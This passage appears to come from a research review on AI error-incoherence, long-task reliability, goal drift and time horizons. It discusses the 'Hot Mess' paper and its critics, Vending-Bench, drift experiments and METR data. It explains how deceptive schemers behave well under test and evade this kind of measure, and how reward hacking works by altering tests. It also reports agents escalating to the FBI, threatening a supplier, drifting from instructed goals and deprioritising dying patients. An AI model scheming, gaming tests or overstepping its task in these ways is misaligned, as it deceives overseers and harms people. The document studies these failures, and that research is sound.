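To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped 5,700 MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but unchanged or higher on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

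The ten-question example suggests a mundane explanation. On easy questions, a larger model may consistently get right what a smaller one got right only sometimes, so its remaining errors are on the few questions it always fails, including any with a faulty answer key. On the hardest questions, it may begin to get some right that the smaller model always failed. Accuracy did improve fastest on the hardest questions, which fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

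Results for two other families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, were broadly similar, except that Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

In February 2026, LessWrong user RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the abstract selectively reported results that fit the paper's argument. The abstract emphasised that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM wrote that coherence stayed level or improved in most of the comparisons by size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the fifth. RobertM thought the upward trends for Qwen3 looked like noise.

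Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of three settings. One of those is the 2023 survey of opinion. The evidence supports his more cautious summary, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence on a fixed task.

### A network that imitates an optimiser

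The other setting was an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues wrote an optimiser, a procedure that improves a solution step by step, to find the lowest point of a function of four variables. The function was much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the optimiser's runs and trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict its next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

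Here, bias is how far the average end point lies from the bottom, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so the larger networks had higher error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

The "attempts" in this experiment are different starting points. The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so from the same start they would have followed the same path every time. This makes low bias harder to interpret. If a network never moved, and its starting points were spread evenly around the bottom of the valley, the average of its end points would be almost exactly right, and it would have hardly any bias without having learned anything. The larger networks did learn,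 since they finished closer to the bottom, but the split between bias and variance is a poor guide to what they learned first.

RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, and that nothing suggests they were pursuing some other goal. A commenter answered that the larger networks' results are still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it. But the training walks all led to the same place, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn, and the experiment couldn't have shown a network skilfully pursuing one. The experiment is still informative about how errors build up over many steps.

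### Averaging several attempts

Error-incoherence also depends on how people use a model. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini attempt each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 attempts. Averaging *E* attempts divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged, as expected from statistical theory.

For the model that is right 60% of the time, averaging four attempts cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.12, and averaging 16 cuts it to 0.03. The squared bias stays at 0.32, so error-incoherence drops from 0.6 to 0.27 and then to 0.09, even though the model and any goals it might be said to have are unchanged.

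Taking the most common answer instead of the average would work better still. With enough attempts, the most common answer is almost always A, which removes the bias as well. The bias comes from including every wrong answer in the average, not from a preference for B.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over several attempts is often impractical for a system that acts in the world. If one attempt out of 16 deletes a company's database, averaging the results does not restore it.

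### Consistent errors and wrong goals

RobertM's main complaint was that people would take the word "incoherence" in its everyday sense, although the paper gave it a narrow technical one. By the technical definition, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this. One commenter defended the measure by arguing that the paper is about highly capable models, so the scores of incapable ones hardly matter. That may be fair to the paper. But the measure gives its most coherent score to a program with no ability and no goal, so it can't be a general measure of either.

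RobertM also distinguished between bias that comes from inability and bias that comes from what a system tends to pursue. Sohl-Dickstein said he found the distinction confusing. The pupil who writes 54 every time shows bias from inability. The error is consistent, but the pupil doesn't want the answer to be 54 and would be glad to hear that it is 56.

A model can also achieve a single aim every time and still score as partly incoherent. If it deliberately failed every question on a four-option test by picking one of the three wrong answers at random, its error-incoherence would be 0.33 by squared error and about 0.63 by cross-entropy. Another commenter raised games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to choose at random. This objection doesn't affect benchmarks with one right answer, but it would matter to anyone applying the measure to bargaining or war games.

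RobertM then imagined a very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why it should reassure anyone that nearly all of its tiny error is variance. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, because a wrong goal that appeared in one run wouldn't persist into the next. His answer works if the tests resemble the situations in which the model could do harm. AI safety researchers call a model a deceptive schemer if it behaves well under test in order to act on a different goal later. Such a model adds nothing to either bias or variance until it acts. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer's failures are bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true by definition, but researchers can only measure those failures after the schemer has begun to fail.

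A hypothetical model could also pick a new wrong goal for each run and pursue it skilfully to the end. Its errors would differ between runs, but each run could be dangerous. The commenter who defended the measure thought such a system would be unstable, because a system that so easily forgets its earlier goals would probably lose its current one too, and flounder. That is plausible for systems whose goal has to survive over many sessions, but less convincing for harm that takes only an afternoon.

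Sohl-Dickstein's best argument is that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but make little effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. More capable models will therefore get better at reaching the outcomes they were trained for, but it is unclear what their remaining failures will look like.

### The revised wording

Another of the paper's authors, commenting on RobertM's post, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term. This author listed two other possible meanings of coherence that the paper did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are related. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

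Hägele and colleagues then revised both the paper and the blog post. In the earlier abstract, they wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". They changed this to "the more incoherent their failures become", and now call their measure "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, they describe an "inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. They add that their method needs well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

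The original and revised abstracts contain the same main prediction, that future AI systems will sometimes cause accidents but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments support the part about accidents better than the part about misaligned goals, because none of them included a model with a misaligned goal that the measure could have detected.

### Are optimisers rare?

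Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that some rule takes it from each state to the next. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero". Roughly, a system picked at random has no chance of being one of them, just as a dart thrown at a line has no chance of hitting one exact point.

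RobertM answered, using a passage written by the model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems able to produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models can do both because training pushes systems towards useful behaviour instead of picking them at random.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed with this reply and said it was his point, because developers have to work for every interesting property. But then the argument gives no reason to expect one kind of failure over the other, since systems that pursue exactly the goal their developers intended also have measure zero. Experiments have to settle whether training produces a reliable optimiser before or after it produces the right goal, and the artificial valley is the only experiment designed to do so.

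The paper's other theoretical reason is stronger. Small random errors accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. Whether capable models will learn to correct them is again an empirical question.

### When the training goal is wrong

Even a system that does exactly what its training rewarded can fail, if the reward was badly chosen. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts:

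bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>.

The first is how far the model's average behaviour departs from the training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. If someone sets a thermostat to 25 °C but wants 20 °C, its bias<sub>spec</sub> is 5 degrees. A crude thermostat might let the temperature drift around 25 °C with a variance of 4, which gives an error-incoherence of 4/(5² + 4), or about 0.14. A better one might reduce the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence to less than 0.002, while still keeping the room 5 degrees too hot on average.

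Hägele and colleagues worry that the same will happen with AI. As models improve, variance and bias<sub>mesa</sub> should shrink towards zero, leaving bias<sub>spec</sub> as the main source of error. They believe their own tasks had no significant fault of this kind, so they can't tell from their results how common it is. They recommend more research on it, including on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass.

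This considerably narrows the claim about hot messes, which applies only to goals that nobody trained for. If the training goal itself is wrong, the same reasoning predicts that more capable models will fail more consistently.

### Reliability in the newest models

No one appears to have repeated the decomposition on models released in 2026. *From drift to hot mess failures* adopts the narrower name for the measure and proposes a way to evaluate long tasks, but reports no new results. The closest recent evidence is from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 18 models could get easy questions right every time.

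Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, and given several chances they solved every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged only 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best of these consistency scores, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. For some other models, the gap between what they could do at best and what they did every time was as wide as 80 percentage points.

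Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general, but the gap between the rate of success on one try and the rate of consistent success is real.

This strict score measures something different from error-incoherence. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails the same 3%, so it gets 97% of the questions right four times in a row. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt, so it gets only 0.97⁴, or 89%, right four times in a row. If each question has one tempting wrong answer, the first model has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.97. The model with lower error-incoherence is more reliable here, but only because the two models are equally accurate.

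Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the best models usually have the ability to answer these questions but don't always apply it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised. The results are weak evidence about goals, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. A model that miscounts coffee mugs, for example, has probably misread the picture, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text.

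## Consistency of purpose over long tasks

Reliability matters even more when a single job takes hundreds of actions. Persistence matters too. The order a shopkeeper places in March should still serve the same goal as the one in February.

Many people expect this kind of coherence to rise with useful capability almost by definition. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that solving a new problem means breaking it into problems already solved and combining the results, which an agent can't do if it loses track of what it is doing halfway through. The commenter accepted that a system could beat most people at most tasks without this skill, but AI companies aren't trying to build that system. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) cites OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that long-term coherence was what language models were missing.

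### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. More generally, if the chance of getting a step right is *p*, the number of steps at which success falls to a level *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this calculation to argue that tiny gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

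The formula assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. If the 99% agent notices and fixes some of its errors, without any other downside, the numbers change greatly.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent can therefore work a hundred times longer without making fewer slips or having a firmer purpose.

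Sinha and colleagues tested the formula's other assumption, that the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

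Part of the reason is that earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped the models that didn't reason.

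Sinha and colleagues then tested how many numbers the leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. The formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. But a few lines of ordinary code would do the same sums without errors, so the number of steps a system can execute can't by itself measure intelligence or goal-directedness.

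### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench is closer to real work. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and restock. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's final net worth in cash and unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and had one person play for five hours.

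| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The simulated clock moves forward only when the model uses a tool, so a program that did nothing would apparently finish with its original $500, more than four of the nine models averaged.

The failures were extreme, but they usually began with a small problem. An agent would try to restock on the morning of a delivery, before the goods had arrived, and treat the resulting error message as a disaster. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and emailed every day with shorter deadlines, the last of which was one second.

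Haiku was persistent, but it had no way of noticing its own mistake. It had checked the storeroom once, too early, and a second look would have shown that the goods were there.

A lack of memory doesn't explain these failures well. Models could see their last 30,000 tokens and save notes, and Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after that window filled. Across the nine models, the day the window filled and the day sales stopped correlated at only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. It also sold no more when the researchers removed the daily fee, and often just waited for the next day.

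Newer benchmarks are longer or more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several of them. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and another version has several agents compete. Others simulate a supermarket or a group of online shops sharing a warehouse. The paper also points out that a final balance is of little use in explaining why an agent succeeded. Some of the newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

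### Goal drift

An agent can also stay competent but start pursuing a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They instructed four models to manage a simulated investment fund and either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed for the opposite goal, without ordering the model to change. An agent that puts 80% of its available money into suitable shares when left alone, but 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2.

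With a plain instruction to maximise profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Drift fell sharply when the models were told that profit was their "one and only goal" and to ignore emissions. This makes the high scores harder to interpret, because a good employee who kept getting such emails from the fund's stakeholders might also conclude that the original instruction was out of date.

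In a harder test, models were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell shares than by buying the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues suspected that models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Models drifted much less when the profit-seeking phase was replaced with filler text of the same length, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main problem. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

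More recent models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of the pressure test in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when a model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

They also changed the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions) from profit to emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B consistently kept making money, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. The same persistence would have earned them a good score if the goal had stayed the same.

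Another of their tests shows more clearly that persistence isn't always good. The model had to order the queue in an emergency room, with insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the recent models kept to the insurance rule. This counted as low drift, so they scored better than a model that moved a dying uninsured patient to the front would have.

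### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how well AI models handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

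The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

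METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

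A model with a week-long horizon may work for much less than a week. METR notes that models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also tries to exclude work that is long only because there is a lot of it. For example, it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system does count as long, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones. Adding up 2,176 numbers isn't a long task by this standard, since several people could each add up a part.

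METR found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from random slips, it would have succeeded about half the time on each of these tasks. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model couldn't do, not from losing track of the task.

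Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, likewise found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

Models are weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

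### Where the persistence comes from

The original METR paper attributes longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These are abilities, so a long horizon is good evidence of capability, at least for tasks like METR's, but much weaker evidence about goals.

Some of the persistence that models show on long tasks comes from the software around them. Whenever a model in Vending-Bench stopped using its tools, the program sent it a message telling it to continue its mission. METR chooses and adjusts the software around each model before testing it. If a model finishes a task only because the software keeps prompting it to continue, we wouldn't credit it with much determination.

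Arike and colleagues also tested only goals that they had written into the prompt, and they say that goals acquired in training need separate study. The models that switched from pursuing profit to reducing emissions as soon as the prompt changed had shown that they could pursue profit, but not that they cared about it. Their real goal may have been to follow the system prompt, although the Gemini models mostly followed the user when Menon and colleagues left the system prompt unchanged and had a user ask for the opposite goal.

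An experimenter could delete the instruction halfway through a task and change the situation so that the earlier actions no longer served the goal. A model that was only copying its earlier behaviour would repeat those actions, while one that had taken on the goal would look for new ones. But a model that looked for new actions might instead be inferring from the record what the user would have wanted.

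### Longer tasks and less repeatable errors

Models can complete longer tasks even as their remaining errors become less repeatable, because error-incoherence measures only the share of error that varies between attempts. If an older model always fails the same half of its long tasks, and a newer one fails each of them one time in ten, the newer model is more capable but its errors are less repeatable.

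Longer tasks also give models more chances to make one-off slips, which fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors vary more when models take more actions. But this needn't be true of every long task. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the one-third of tasks where its results were mixed, its error-incoherence near its horizon would be only about 0.17, so most of its error there would repeat across attempts.

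Vending-Bench has an example of the opposite pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than any other model, but in at least one of its five runs it sold nothing.
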